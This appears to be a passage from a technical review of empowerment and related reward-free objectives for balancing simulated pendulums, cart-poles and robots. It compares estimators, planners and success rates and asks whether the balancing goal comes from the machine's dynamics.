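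The estimated landscape resembled the one calculated from the equations, and the trained policy swung the pendulum from the bottom to the top and balanced it. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) had already proposed estimating empowerment from images of systems with unknown dynamics, with stabilisation as one application. With images, the designer no longer has to identify angle and velocity as the relevant variables, but still has to choose a view that shows little besides the rod.

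### Which estimators find the upright peak

Zhao and colleagues compared their estimator, Latent-GCE, with four others on a ball in a box and a pendulum. All five gave high empowerment in the middle of the box. On the pendulum, only Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues produced landscapes like the calculated one. The other three were Mohamed and Rezende's method and two skill-discovery methods, one by Eysenbach and colleagues and one by Sharma and colleagues. Mohamed and Rezende's method also failed to give the upright position high empowerment in the image version of the pendulum. The skill-discovery methods have a different purpose, and this comparison doesn't test how well they serve it.

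The reference landscape somewhat favours Latent-GCE, because Zhao and colleagues calculated it with a linear approximation over three steps that has the same mathematical form as the channel their method learns. A resemblance between the two landscapes shows that the method can recover this approximation from data, but does not show that it can recover exact empowerment.

A good empowerment landscape also did not guarantee good control. In the same comparison, the method of Karl and colleagues found the peak, but only Latent-GCE consistently stabilised the pendulum. Karl and colleagues had reported reliable swing-ups with their own program, so the result may depend on the implementation.

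Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a partly independent check in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They re-implemented Mohamed and Rezende's method and Latent-GCE, starting from the published code for the latter. The empowerment peak was again at upright with Latent-GCE, but not with Mohamed and Rezende's method. Each landscape came from a single training run, and they did not use either one to balance a pendulum.

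Ji and colleagues then applied both methods to larger simulations. In one, a four-legged robot could gain empowerment by walking to the middle of a walled arena, but agents trained with either method hardly moved. In another, empowerment depended only on the position of a ball. Latent-GCE sometimes led the robot to the ball, but the robot kicked it into a corner, where empowerment should be low. The published code does not include the version of Latent-GCE that compresses its inputs, so Ji and colleagues had to reconstruct it, and some of the failure may come from their reconstruction.

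Their own method estimates empowerment from the number of distinguishable skills that an agent can carry out from a state, where a skill is a policy that reacts to what happens. It did lead the robot to the middle of the arena and to the ball. However, one variant became so sensitive to small disturbances in the robot's motion that its estimates rose while the robot did nothing useful. An agent that maximises a learned estimate can therefore exploit errors in the estimate, which is not a risk when the controller computes empowerment from correct equations.

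Other recent work combines empowerment with a task. For example, *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) uses empowerment to guide exploration while the agent also learns a model of the reward. Experiments like this can show that empowerment helps an agent learn, but not that empowerment alone would make it balance.

### What the designer still chooses

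| Experiment | Machine | Equations supplied | What the agent senses | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Pendulum | No | Angle and velocity | Near upright after about 250 steps, steady after 3 episodes |
| Karl and colleagues | Pendulum | Yes | Angle and velocity | Swings up and balances |
| Karl and colleagues | Two-legged robot | No | 24 measurements | Balances in snapshots |
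| Zhao and colleagues | Pendulum | No | Angle and velocity | Swings up and balances |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pendulum | No | Two images | Swings up and balances |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cart-pole | No | Four state variables | Similar to agents trained on a reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hopper | No | State of the robot | Stands for 200 steps |

These simulations show that an agent can learn enough about a pendulum from its own movements to find the upright position and stay there. This rules out the explanation that balancing in the earlier results depended on equations only a designer could provide.

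The designer still chooses the horizon, the actions, the assumed noise or power, and what the agent senses. This last choice can have a large effect. When Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over all 42 variables of the four-legged robot and its ball, the robot learned skills that spread out across the arena. When they computed it over the ball's position alone, the robot learned to kick and dribble the ball in different directions, although the two versions also differed in where the robot and the ball started. In a computer game in which the agent gathers materials and fights enemies, they computed empowerment over the agent's possessions and left out its health and hunger. They explain that the agent might otherwise have gained empowerment from skills such as lowering its own health.

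Simulation also helps because the system can be reset and falls do no damage. Regular resets gave Jung and colleagues' agent repeated practice at swinging up, although it first reached the top before any reset. A machine that cannot get up after a fall, such as a cart-pole whose pole lands on the cart, would need someone or something to set it upright again for an agent to keep learning by trial and error.

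### Evidence from physical machines

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment in which empowerment alone balanced a physical machine. The search did not cover news or company reports, so such an experiment may exist. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues wrote that researchers still had very little experience with empowerment on real robots. They named one exception, a basic demonstration on Sony's robot dog AIBO, which did not involve balancing. Karl and colleagues left physical systems to future work.

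The amount of data need not be an obstacle for a pendulum. Jung and colleagues' agent needed at most 1,500 steps of 0.2 seconds, or five minutes of movement, although their empowerment calculation was too slow for real-time control. A million steps of 0.05 seconds, the step length Karl and colleagues used, would take about 14 hours, which is a long but possible time to run a motor. Collecting data would be harder with a legged robot that can damage itself when it falls.

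Training in simulation avoids most of this. In *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026), a learned policy swings up and balances a real pendulum that has no motor at its own joint, so all its energy must come through the arm that carries it. The policy learned in simulation and did not change once it was running on the machine. Its hand-written reward penalises the pendulum's speed near upright but not during the swing-up. Karl and colleagues had said that this relation between angle and speed, which their empowerment landscape contained, would be particularly hard to model by hand, but a designer has done so, at least for a pendulum. Karl and colleagues' trained policy could in principle also run on a real pendulum, but it would first have to cope with delays and sensor errors, which their pendulum equations leave out.

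## Failures, and comparison with other reward-free objectives

Most of the successes so far were shown in one plotted run per machine, which gives little idea of how often the method fails. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this over repeated runs. With empowerment as the only objective, the single pendulum spent at most 59 per cent of the measured time upright, and the double pendulum almost none. These runs used a planner instead of greedy control, and the results depend heavily on the choice of planner.

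### Planning with sampled action sequences

Model predictive control is a standard engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In the sampling-based version, the program

1. takes its current plan, a list of actions for the next T steps,
2. makes many random variations of the plan,
3. simulates the result of each variation and scores it,
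4. uses the scores to improve the plan,
5. carries out the first action, moves the rest of the plan forward by one step, and repeats the process.

Earlier empowerment calculations did not fit this scheme well, because they involve two separate sets of actions. The linear approximation considers small pushes around the path that the machine would follow with its motor off. The controller then works out separately which push to make. Chung and colleagues use one distribution for both purposes. It is a Gaussian whose mean, ū, is the plan that the controller intends to carry out, and empowerment measures the effect of small pushes around the path that this plan produces:

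E(x, ū) = max over Σ_u of ½ ln det(F Σ_u Fᵀ + Σ_ε).

Here x is the current state and F is the sensitivity matrix, which now depends on the plan as well as the state. Σ_ε is the covariance of the noise, and Σ_u is the covariance of the small pushes, which water-filling determines. The noise is the same for every plan, so this score differs from the channel capacity around the planned path only by a constant. If the plan is to do nothing, the score gives the usual empowerment of the state.

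A plan can therefore raise its score by taking the machine through sensitive states. A plan that swings a hanging pendulum high enough will tend to score better than one that leaves it at the bottom, because gravity amplifies small pushes when the pendulum is above the horizontal.

The method also needs fewer derivatives, because a sampling planner only has to compare scores. A controller that follows the gradient of empowerment has to differentiate F, which already contains the first derivatives of the motion.

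Chung and colleagues tested four ways of improving the plan:

- Random shooting draws action sequences at random and takes the best.
- Predictive sampling adds random noise to the current plan and keeps the best result.
- The cross-entropy method (CEM) selects the sequences with the highest scores, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats.
- Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the sampled sequences, with much more weight on those with high scores.

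### How often the pendulums stayed upright

Every run starts with the machine hanging down. A single pendulum or cart-pole counts as upright when its angle is within 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) of vertical, and for the double pendulum both links must be upright at once. The figures below are the share of time spent upright after the initial swing-up phase, averaged over 10 random seeds.

| Machine and objective | Random shooting | Predictive sampling | CEM | MPPI |
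|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, empowerment alone | 50% | 49% | 59% | 23% |
| Single pendulum, with task reward | 95% | 78% | 100% | 93% |
| Cart-pole, empowerment alone | 22% | 81% | 76% | 24% |
| Cart-pole, with task reward | 79% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Double pendulum, empowerment alone | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Double pendulum, with task reward | 0% | 86% | 46% | 0% |

The success rates that Chung and colleagues report are shares of time spent upright, so a value of 50 per cent could mean that half the runs balanced throughout or that every run was upright half the time. The limit of 0.1 radians is also fairly strict. A pendulum that kept swaying 10 degrees to either side would score poorly, although an observer might well say it was balancing.

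With empowerment alone, the cart-pole was upright for between 22 and 81 per cent of the time, depending only on the optimiser. A low figure for one optimiser is therefore weak evidence against empowerment. The single pendulum's result is harder to attribute to the choice of optimiser, because none kept it upright for more than 59 per cent of the time, even though it is the simplest of the three machines and earlier controllers had held it upright in their plotted runs. The results also contrast with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose policy, trained on empowerment, controlled a cart-pole about as well as policies trained on a reward. They measured the average squared angle, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

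### Adding a sparse task reward

The task reward counts the steps in a plan during which the machine is upright. Chung and colleagues call it a cost, although the planner maximises it. Planning with this reward alone failed on all three machines with every optimiser. From the hanging position, almost every sampled plan fails to reach the top and scores zero, so swinging a little higher usually doesn't improve a plan's score.

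The combined score is

0.0001 · E + (number of upright steps).

One additional upright step counts as much as 10,000 nats of empowerment, so empowerment hardly matters unless two plans have the same number of upright steps. At the bottom, nearly all plans have none, so the choice between them depends on empowerment. Once the swing is high enough for some plans to reach the top, the choice depends mainly on the task reward.

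The combination did better than empowerment alone in ten of the twelve cases, and in the other two both scored zero. This suggests that empowerment is good at guiding a pendulum to the top but less good at keeping it within a narrow band there. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether empowerment is better than a well-designed reward. A dense reward, which increases steadily as the pendulum approaches upright, would also have guided the planner from the bottom, and Chung and colleagues do not report testing one.

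### The double pendulum in 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 simulation by Tiomkin and colleagues, greedy empowerment control swung up a double pendulum and balanced it. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) used a controller based on the 2024 calculation as a baseline for a new objective, and that controller did not stabilise their double pendulum.

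| | Tiomkin and colleagues | Chung and colleagues | Shah and Tiomkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Middle joint | Not given | Base joint |
| Controller | Greedy | Four sampling planners | Action with the highest computed empowerment |
| Horizon | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Measure | Position at the end of a 30 s run | Share of time upright after the swing-up | Average height of the tip in the last tenth of the run |
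| Runs | 1 | 10 per planner | 1, without randomness |
| Result | Both links upright | 0 to 3% | 0.54, where 0 is hanging and 1 is upright |

The difference in measures could account for part of the gap, since Chung and colleagues' measure does not count reaching the top briefly or staying slightly outside the limit. The single run from 2024 could also be an exception.

The results also depend on the optimiser. Random shooting and MPPI scored zero even with the task reward, so their failure with empowerment alone may be due to weak search. With the task reward, predictive sampling and CEM kept the same double pendulum upright for 86 and 46 per cent of the time, so both planners can find the actions needed to balance it. With empowerment alone, they scored 0 and 3 per cent.

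Shah and Tiomkin's baseline shows that methods other than sampling planners can also fail. But their experiment differs from the 2024 one because the motor is at the base instead of the middle joint, which changes which movements the controller can correct. The horizon could also matter, but none of the three papers reports the empowerment horizon for the double pendulum.

Tiomkin is an author of all three papers, but neither of the 2026 papers explains the discrepancy, so its cause is unknown. A direct test would be to run the 2024 controller on its original machine from many starting states and apply the stricter measure.

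### A hopper that settles in a crouch

Chung and colleagues also dropped a simulated one-legged hopper from above the ground, and it fell into a position where it had little control. With empowerment as its only objective, the planner got the hopper off the ground and into a crouch that it could hold indefinitely. The usual empowerment controller failed on the hopper, and the robot's empowerment fluctuated widely before dropping to a low value.

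They had not expected the crouch, and explain that the hopper is more controllable in that position than with its leg straight. This is probably because a bent leg can extend or fold further, while a straight leg can only fold, though the paper does not give this reason. Zhao and colleagues' hopper had kept its torso at about standing height, but it followed a trained policy and may have used a different horizon, so the two results need not conflict.

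The crouch is a success by the standard of empowerment, but would be a failure if the designer had wanted the robot to stand up straight. The most controllable position for a pendulum happens to be the one engineers usually want, but the hopper shows that this need not hold for other machines. Chung and colleagues give no success rate for the recovery, so it is unclear how reliably it happens.

### Longer horizons and more samples

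Chung and colleagues found that letting the controller look further ahead, a natural response to these failures, does not steadily improve performance. They describe their method as highly sensitive to its settings, especially the horizon, and say that nobody has a general way to choose it. They do not report results for a range of horizons, so how performance varies with the horizon is unknown.

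Their finding agrees with earlier work by Salge and colleagues, who varied a single pendulum's settings and found that both very short and very long time steps caused failures. A planner with a longer horizon also has more actions to choose, so a given number of samples covers the possible plans more sparsely.

The method also needs many simulated plans at every step, particularly on complex machines. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that sampling planners with well-designed task cost functions can often solve harder problems, such as walking or handling objects with a robotic hand, with fewer samples. They suspect that empowerment gives the planner a more complicated landscape to search. Empowerment saves the designer from writing a detailed cost function but requires more computation.

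### Causal entropic forcing

Empowerment is not the only objective that has produced balancing without a reward for it. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which it has more varied futures. They consider all the paths that the system could follow from its present state x over a time τ, if random noise acted on it. The entropy of these paths is

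S(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the sum (strictly an integral) covers every possible path. The force points in the direction in which S increases fastest, and a constant called the causal path temperature sets its strength.

In their cart-pole simulation, a force acting only on the cart swung up a hanging pole and then kept it upright, with small movements that reminded them of the way people sway when standing. They explain that from the top the pole can easily swing to any other angle. A pole that kept whirling would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which limits the variety of its motion.

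This worked only if the time τ was longer than the pole takes to swing through a half circle under gravity, and the characteristic energy of the forcing exceeded the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The forcing was therefore strong, whereas most of the empowerment experiments deliberately used weak motors.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the definition cannot explain the result. The entropy of a path is the total randomness added by its steps, and if the noise is equally strong everywhere, every step adds the same amount. Ten coin tosses that decide the pushes on a pole contain ten bits of randomness whether the pole is upright or hanging. Gravity spreads the resulting paths further apart in one case, but it doesn't change the entropy of the sequence. All starting states then have the same path entropy, so there is no direction in which it increases and therefore no force.

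Kappen considers some ways around this. Walls that absorb the system would make path entropy depend on the state, but the walls would then cause the balancing, and he notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their walls as elastic. Hidden variables might also help, but he does not think they explain the cart-pole. In continuous time the path entropy is infinite, and a finite version requires a reference motion that the original paper does not specify. Kappen's comment contains a calculation but no new simulation, so he challenges the explanation for the balancing more than the observation that the simulated pole stood up.

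The argument does not affect empowerment, which depends on how far apart different actions can move the final state relative to a fixed amount of noise. The "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing, which Tiomkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem similarly. It measures the mutual information between a single initial push and the states that follow, and ignores variety that the agent does not cause. The 2024 swing-up of a single pendulum used this variant, so it provides little evidence about the original principle.

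### Controllable information production

Shah and Tiomkin object that the designer must choose which actions and which later sensor readings enter the mutual information that defines empowerment, and that this choice influences what the agent does. The objection has some force, since adding distance sensors in the earlier simulations of balls in a box could make the balls stay close together. Shah and Tiomkin also object that mutual information has no principled connection to optimal control.

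Their alternative, controllable information production (CIP), is the rate at which small deviations from a planned path would grow if nobody corrected them. It is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents along the path:

CIP = Σ λ_i, over all λ_i > 0.

A faster spread means that an observer of the motion keeps gaining information about tiny differences in the starting state, hence the term "information production". For the frictionless 1-metre pendulum in the earlier worked example, CIP would be about 3.13 nats per second when upright and zero when hanging.

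To estimate it, the program works backwards along a plan of T steps. With J_t as the Jacobian of the motion at step t and I as the identity matrix, it starts with Y_T = I and calculates

Y_t = I + J_tᵀ Y_(t+1) J_t, and finally CIP ≈ (1/2T) ln det Y_0.

Directions in which deviations grow make Y large, and the identity matrix prevents directions in which deviations shrink from cancelling this effect. Shah and Tiomkin obtain this recursion by removing the term for the controller's corrections from the equation used to design an optimal feedback controller. They prove that the rate of growth remaining after an optimal controller's corrections cannot exceed CIP.

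CIP was tested with an improved version of CEM on a cart-pole, a double pendulum, a triple pendulum with a motor at every joint, and a "gibbon", a flat humanoid figure that hangs from its feet. The table gives the average height of the tip or head over the last tenth of the run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright.

| Machine | CIP | Empowerment | Variety of visited states, same planner | Best of four learned methods |
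|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

CIP brought all four machines upright and kept them there. Empowerment did so only with the cart-pole. Shah and Tiomkin say that on the double pendulum it partly succeeded, then fell to a less favourable state. If the links are equally long, the tip is at a height of 0.5 when one of two links points up, and at 0.33 when one of three does. Empowerment's average heights of 0.54 and 0.34 would fit machines that got stuck near these positions, although a machine that kept swinging could have the same average.

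The comparison with empowerment is not quite fair, because CIP had a sampling planner and empowerment did not. Chung and colleagues' experiment partly corrects for this, since their double pendulum was upright only 3 per cent of the time when CEM, a sampling planner, maximised empowerment. But they used a different measure and perhaps a different motor, so we can't tell from their result how much of CIP's advantage comes from the objective.

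The comparison with variety of visited states is cleaner because it used the same planner as empowerment. Scoring each plan by how widely its states were spread out did not balance any of the machines. The four learned methods, which rewarded distinguishable skills, even coverage of the state space or surprising observations, also failed. Shah and Tiomkin suggest that an agent can find many distinguishable skills that are easier than balancing, such as holding a few stable poses. An agent rewarded for surprise may abandon a motion once it can predict it, or keep returning to fast motion that it cannot predict.

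CIP still leaves some choices to the designer. The planning horizon ranged from 128 to 512 steps and the number of sampled plans from 512 to 2,048, depending on the machine. The penalty on motor effort was zero for the cart-pole and double pendulum, 2.5 for the triple pendulum and 9 for the gibbon. Shah and Tiomkin also warn that the planner can get stuck at a local maximum.

Despite its name, CIP contains no term for how strongly the agent's actions affect the state. Its Jacobians describe only how existing deviations grow. If a machine had an unstable part that its motor could not affect, that instability would still raise CIP, whereas the 2024 control Lyapunov exponents would exclude it. This made little difference on these four machines, because their motors could stabilise the upright position.

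### Agents that use their options

Empowerment, as explained earlier, depends on what an agent could do. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed an objective that depends on what it actually does. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to act as variably as possible for as long as possible. The value of a state s is

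V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t)],

where the sum covers all future steps t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set their relative importance.

In the cart-pole task used by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent can push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing. If the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track, the system enters an absorbing state. The occupancy agent kept the pole from falling, but swung it from side to side through a wide range of angles while the cart moved back and forth along the track. They compare this behaviour to dancing.

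Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put three other agents on the same cart-pole. The first maximised three-step empowerment and stayed near upright, with constant small corrections. The second received a reward of 1 for every step before a fall and behaved similarly, because the upright position is the safest with respect to both limits. The third minimised expected free energy, so it tried to keep its future states close to a set of preferred ones, and it also avoided large angles. They prove that in a deterministic world, over an unlimited discounted future, this third agent is equivalent to the agent rewarded for survival.

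These results make the cart-pole a poor test of how the objectives differ when a fall is coded as an absorbing state. Any agent that wants to avoid that state has to keep the pole up, whatever else it values. The occupancy agent has no other reason to keep it up. Without absorbing states, a deterministic cart-pole would offer the same five actions everywhere, so every state would have the value α ln 5/(1 − γ). The agent would then push at random and let the pole fall. This follows from their formula, and they note more generally that their principle amounts to a random walk in uniform surroundings.

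*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) similarly suggests that such agents appear to pursue goals because acting as randomly as possible now could leave them with less variety later. For example, a simulated four-legged robot had no guidance except that its run ended if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. The occupancy agent learned to stay up while it walked, jumped and spun. An agent rewarded for survival also learned to stay up but spent long periods in one place.

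Maximising occupancy can also favour a loss of control. In another version of the cart-pole, the agent's pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. For positive β, the agent spent more time there as β increased, even though this considerably shortened its life in some settings. Random failures make the next state less predictable, which raises the second entropy. They would tend to lower empowerment, which subtracts variation that the agent's actions do not determine.

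### Which objectives lead to balancing

Some other reward-free objectives also produce balancing, but not every objective that keeps future options open does. The most informative cases are swing-ups from a hanging start, where the agent cannot succeed just by avoiding a fall. Empowerment, the kicked variant of causal entropic forcing, control Lyapunov exponents and CIP have each swung at least one machine upright. All four have high values where small deviations have large later effects, and these values stay high when the machine stands still, so an agent can remain at the top without lowering its objective.

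Objectives that require actual variety conflict with balancing. For example, one-step predictive information is the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next. A perfectly balanced pole produces the same reading every time, so this mutual information is zero. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) uses the cart-pole swing-up as a test because balancing requires low entropy in the sensor readings, while maximising predictive information requires high entropy.

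The evidence is uneven even among objectives that favour sensitivity. CIP has the best results on machines with several links, but these results come from one paper, which used settings chosen for each machine. Empowerment has a longer record on single pendulums and cart-poles, but the repeated runs of 2026 show that its success there still depends strongly on the controller.

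## Whether the goal comes from the system's own dynamics

A pendulum that swings itself upright and stays there looks as if it has a goal, although the program does not name upright as a target. It is tempting to conclude that the goal comes from the pendulum's own physics. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody specified a target state.
2. The machine reaches one particular state from many starting states and stays there.
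3. The machine's dynamics determine which state that is.
4. Therefore the goal arises from the dynamics.

Jung and colleagues write more cautiously that greedy empowerment control can produce "a seemingly goal-driven behavior", which they describe as a by-product of an agent following a universal rule. They credit the dynamics mainly because the program computes empowerment the same way for every machine, so differences in the preferred state should come from the machine. They also point out that the controller looks only a short way ahead, so it is not guided by information about a distant target.

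Jung and colleagues used the same formula for every machine but chose the horizon and the noise separately for each task, so some of the difference between machines could come from their choices.

### Whether anyone specified a target

In the single-pendulum programs, nobody specified a target directly. The equations measure the angle from upright, but measuring it from the horizontal would not change any empowerment value. The acrobot is an exception because the designers derived its balance action from the handstand.

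Jung and colleagues also introduced the target through trial and error, because they judged the horizon by whether the machine balanced. This gave them less influence than writing a target would have. In the sweep of 225 settings described earlier, tuning could determine whether the pendulum ended upright, still swinging or at the bottom, but no setting held the rod at an angle such as 20 degrees from upright.

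### How many starting states lead to upright

Most of the swing-up runs began from the same state, hanging at rest, but they still give some evidence about other starting states. A greedy controller with a fixed model has no memory, so apart from sampling error, its choice depends only on the current state and not on how the machine reached it. Every state along a successful swing-up therefore counts as a starting state from which the controller succeeds. These states still form only a single curve through the pendulum's two-dimensional state space.

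The bicycle provides broader evidence because its 143 trials covered a grid of lean angles and roll rates. For the cart-pole, Klyubin and colleagues mapped which push the controller would choose in 301 × 301 combinations of pole angle and angular speed, and marked two regions where neither push can prevent a fall. They do not report from how many of the mapped states the controller balances the pole.

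The double pendulum fits the argument less well. Greedy control brought it upright in one 2024 run, but the 2026 controllers mostly failed to. Shah and Tiomkin say their version falls to a "suboptimal salient state". A machine may therefore have several states that attract an empowerment-maximising controller, and which one it reaches may depend on the controller as well as the physics.

### What the dynamics decide

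With the motor off, friction eventually brings a pendulum to rest at the bottom, the opposite of the state the controller drives it towards. Upright becomes the goal only when a program selects actions by their effect on empowerment. The program doesn't need to specify the upright position, because the pendulum's dynamics determine which high-empowerment state it reaches, but the rule to increase empowerment comes from the program.

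A different objective can also produce different behaviour on the same machine. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built an agent to act as variably as possible, and it swung its cart-pole from side to side instead of holding it still. At most, the argument establishes that the dynamics determine the preferred state once someone has chosen the objective.

For the two positions in which a pendulum can rest without torque, this weaker claim holds over a very wide range of settings. The following calculation extends the earlier worked example and does not appear in the cited papers. It assumes a frictionless pendulum, small deviations, a torque that can vary freely throughout the horizon T, and independent noise on the final angle and velocity. Each position then has two channels. With x = ωT, the product of their squared gains is

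- upright: (sinh² x − x²) / 4ω⁴,
- hanging: (x² − sin² x) / 4ω⁴,

in both cases divided by the product of the two noise variances. The upright value is larger for every positive x, and the stronger channel at upright is always stronger than either channel at hanging. Under water-filling, capacity increases when the stronger gain grows and the product stays fixed. It does not fall when the product then grows as well. Upright therefore has higher empowerment than hanging at every horizon, under every power limit and for every pair of noise levels. At half a second the ratio of the two products is about 1.9, which accounts for the lead of 0.33 nats that remains at high power.

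The calculation compares only two states, so it doesn't show that a controller can get from one to the other. In the landscapes that Salge and colleagues plotted, empowerment still had a high peak at upright, even with the settings that kept the pendulum at the bottom.

Symmetry also explains why the preferred state is exactly upright and not a few degrees to one side. A pendulum behaves the same way if left and right are swapped, so mirror-image states have equal empowerment. If a single state has the highest empowerment, it must therefore be its own mirror image, which leaves only upright and hanging, both with zero velocity. The same is true of every objective that treats left and right alike, so the exactness of the result is not evidence for empowerment in particular.

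The cart-pole has such a mirrored pair of peaks, in the leaning states described earlier. Klyubin and colleagues compare them to Garden of Eden states, which a system can start in but never reach by its own dynamics. The state a machine holds therefore depends on what its motor can sustain as well as on where the peak is.

### What changing the designer's choices would do

Klyubin and colleagues say that empowerment is determined in the same way in every experiment once the agent, its sensors and actuators, their resolution and the horizon are fixed. But this leaves the designer with many choices. Some can change the preferred state, while others mainly affect whether the machine can reach it and stay there.

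| Choice | Change that could move the preferred state | Change that could make it harder to reach or hold |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward varied motion instead of influence | Replace exact empowerment with a poor estimate |
| State variables | Let the agent sense an object that it can move | Leave out the pendulum's speed |
| Noise | Assume so little that a second peak appears | Change the relative noise on angle and speed |
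| Horizon | Extend it to reach a new kind of action | Shorten it until the landscape is flat |
| Action set | Add a ready-made rule for holding another posture | Offer only a few coarse torques |
| Coded fall | Make the limit tighter on one side | Remove it, which might flatten the landscape |

The designer has the most direct influence through the choice of state variables, which can partly specify the goal. In the box-pushing experiment described earlier, places near a movable box became attractive only when the agent could sense the box. Salge and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately. A designer could compute empowerment from a location sensor alone to make an agent concentrate on changing its location.

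For the pendulum, leaving out the speed has a much smaller effect. It removes the ridges that guide the controller to the top, but not the peak there.

Extending the horizon can change which state the agent prefers by bringing new possibilities within reach, or it can remove the preference entirely. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans 100 steps ahead in a maze with 100 squares. The agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is log 100 everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent with unlimited power and knowledge has no reason to prefer one state to another. An empowerment-maximising agent only has preferences if its abilities are limited, and in a simulation the designer sets many of those limits.

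Nobody has run the most informative test of the acrobot's action set, which would replace the balance action with one designed for another unstable equilibrium, such as the first link pointing up while the second hangs down. The designers could derive the new action by linearising the equations at that posture. It would have a distinct effect only near there, so it would add distinguishable outcomes in that region and might create a peak in empowerment. If the acrobot still went to the handstand, this would be strong evidence that the goal comes from the physics. The 2024 double pendulum, which had no balance action, already suggests that the handstand can attract a controller without one.

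The bicycle's fall is coded as an explicit rule, but the rule is symmetric, so it does not by itself favour a lean to either side. A limit of 12 degrees on the left and 4 on the right would probably shift the empowerment peak to the left, because a bicycle leaning right would lose options sooner.

### Why equal noise is a choice of units

Relabelling the states one-to-one does not change channel capacity, because the new labels can be translated back into the old ones and so carry the same information about the actions. Salge and colleagues note that rotating, shifting or rescaling the readings leaves mutual information unchanged. This supports the claim that empowerment is a property of the system rather than of the designer's description of it.

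Empowerment is unaffected by a change of units only if the noise is converted along with the readings. Jung and colleagues gave the noise the same numerical size in every coordinate, which for the pendulum meant a standard deviation of 0.1 radians in angle and 0.1 radians per second in speed. If they had measured the angle in degrees and kept the same number, the standard deviation would have been 0.1 degrees, which is 57 times smaller. Using equal noise treats a radian and a radian per second as equivalent, but the physics of a pendulum doesn't require this.

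This choice can change which of two states has higher empowerment. Two further states, calculated as in the earlier worked example, illustrate the effect:

| Starting state | Angle response | Velocity response | Capacity, equal noise | Capacity, angle noise four times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning 60° from upright, at rest | 0.54 | 0.95 | 2.40 nats | 3.16 nats |
| At the bottom, moving at 6 rad/s | 0.45 | 1.08 | 2.46 nats | 3.05 nats |

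With equal noise, the moving pendulum has slightly more empowerment than the leaning one. If the sensor reads the angle four times more precisely, the leaning pendulum has more. The upright position at rest has more empowerment than either in both cases, because it has the largest response in angle and in velocity. For this pendulum, the choice of units can change the path a controller takes but not which state has the most empowerment.

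The other machines have no such guarantee. On the bicycle, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees for both the lean and the handlebar angle. The permitted lean covers 24 degrees, or about 13 standard deviations, while the handlebar can turn through 160 degrees, or about 88. Differences in handlebar angle can therefore add many distinguishable outcomes, although the task is to control the lean. Jung and colleagues do not report a bicycle experiment with different noise levels for the two angles.

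### Goals that empowerment does not find

The researchers give cases in which maximising empowerment would miss the goal. For example, someone might want a pendulum held at an oblique angle. Jung and colleagues' motor could hold the rod 20 degrees from upright with about 3.4 of its 5 newton-metres, but the controller would still move the rod upright. The researchers reply that balancing upright is the more natural task when nobody has specified one.

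That reply relies on a human sense of what is natural. The rod can rest upright without torque, which sets that position apart from most others, but it can also rest hanging. Most people would call balancing the more interesting of the two, and Klyubin and colleagues claim that empowerment favours states that people intuitively find interesting and challenging. But this intuition may only reflect what people usually want from a pendulum, so it cannot show that upright is a goal of the pendulum itself.

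Klyubin and colleagues consider a cart-pole whose owner wants the pole to fall to the right. They argue that upright is still a good starting position, because an upright pole can easily fall to the right, while a fallen pole cannot be raised again. Maximising empowerment would then be a way to prepare for a goal that has not yet been specified.

This works for their cart-pole because the fall is irreversible, but it does not carry over directly to a freely swinging pendulum. Without friction, a swing-up can be run backwards by applying the same torques in reverse order. Bringing the rod from rest at the top to rest at the bottom therefore takes at least as long as the fastest swing-up. Keeping the rod upright would give no advantage to someone who later wanted it to hang still.

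Mazes raise the same difficulty, because the exit can be anywhere. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares within five steps, depending on where it starts. An agent that maximises empowerment goes to a well-connected square, whether or not the exit is nearby. In that maze, squares with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all other squares. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar relation in a box-pushing world and in random networks.

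Jung and colleagues conclude that a state with high empowerment is a good guess for where to wait when the goal is unknown. This holds only if the goal is about equally likely to be anywhere and every step costs the same. They accept that a designer has to specify rewards if actions have different costs. They also don't calculate whether upright is central in this sense for a pendulum, so the result for mazes may not explain balancing.

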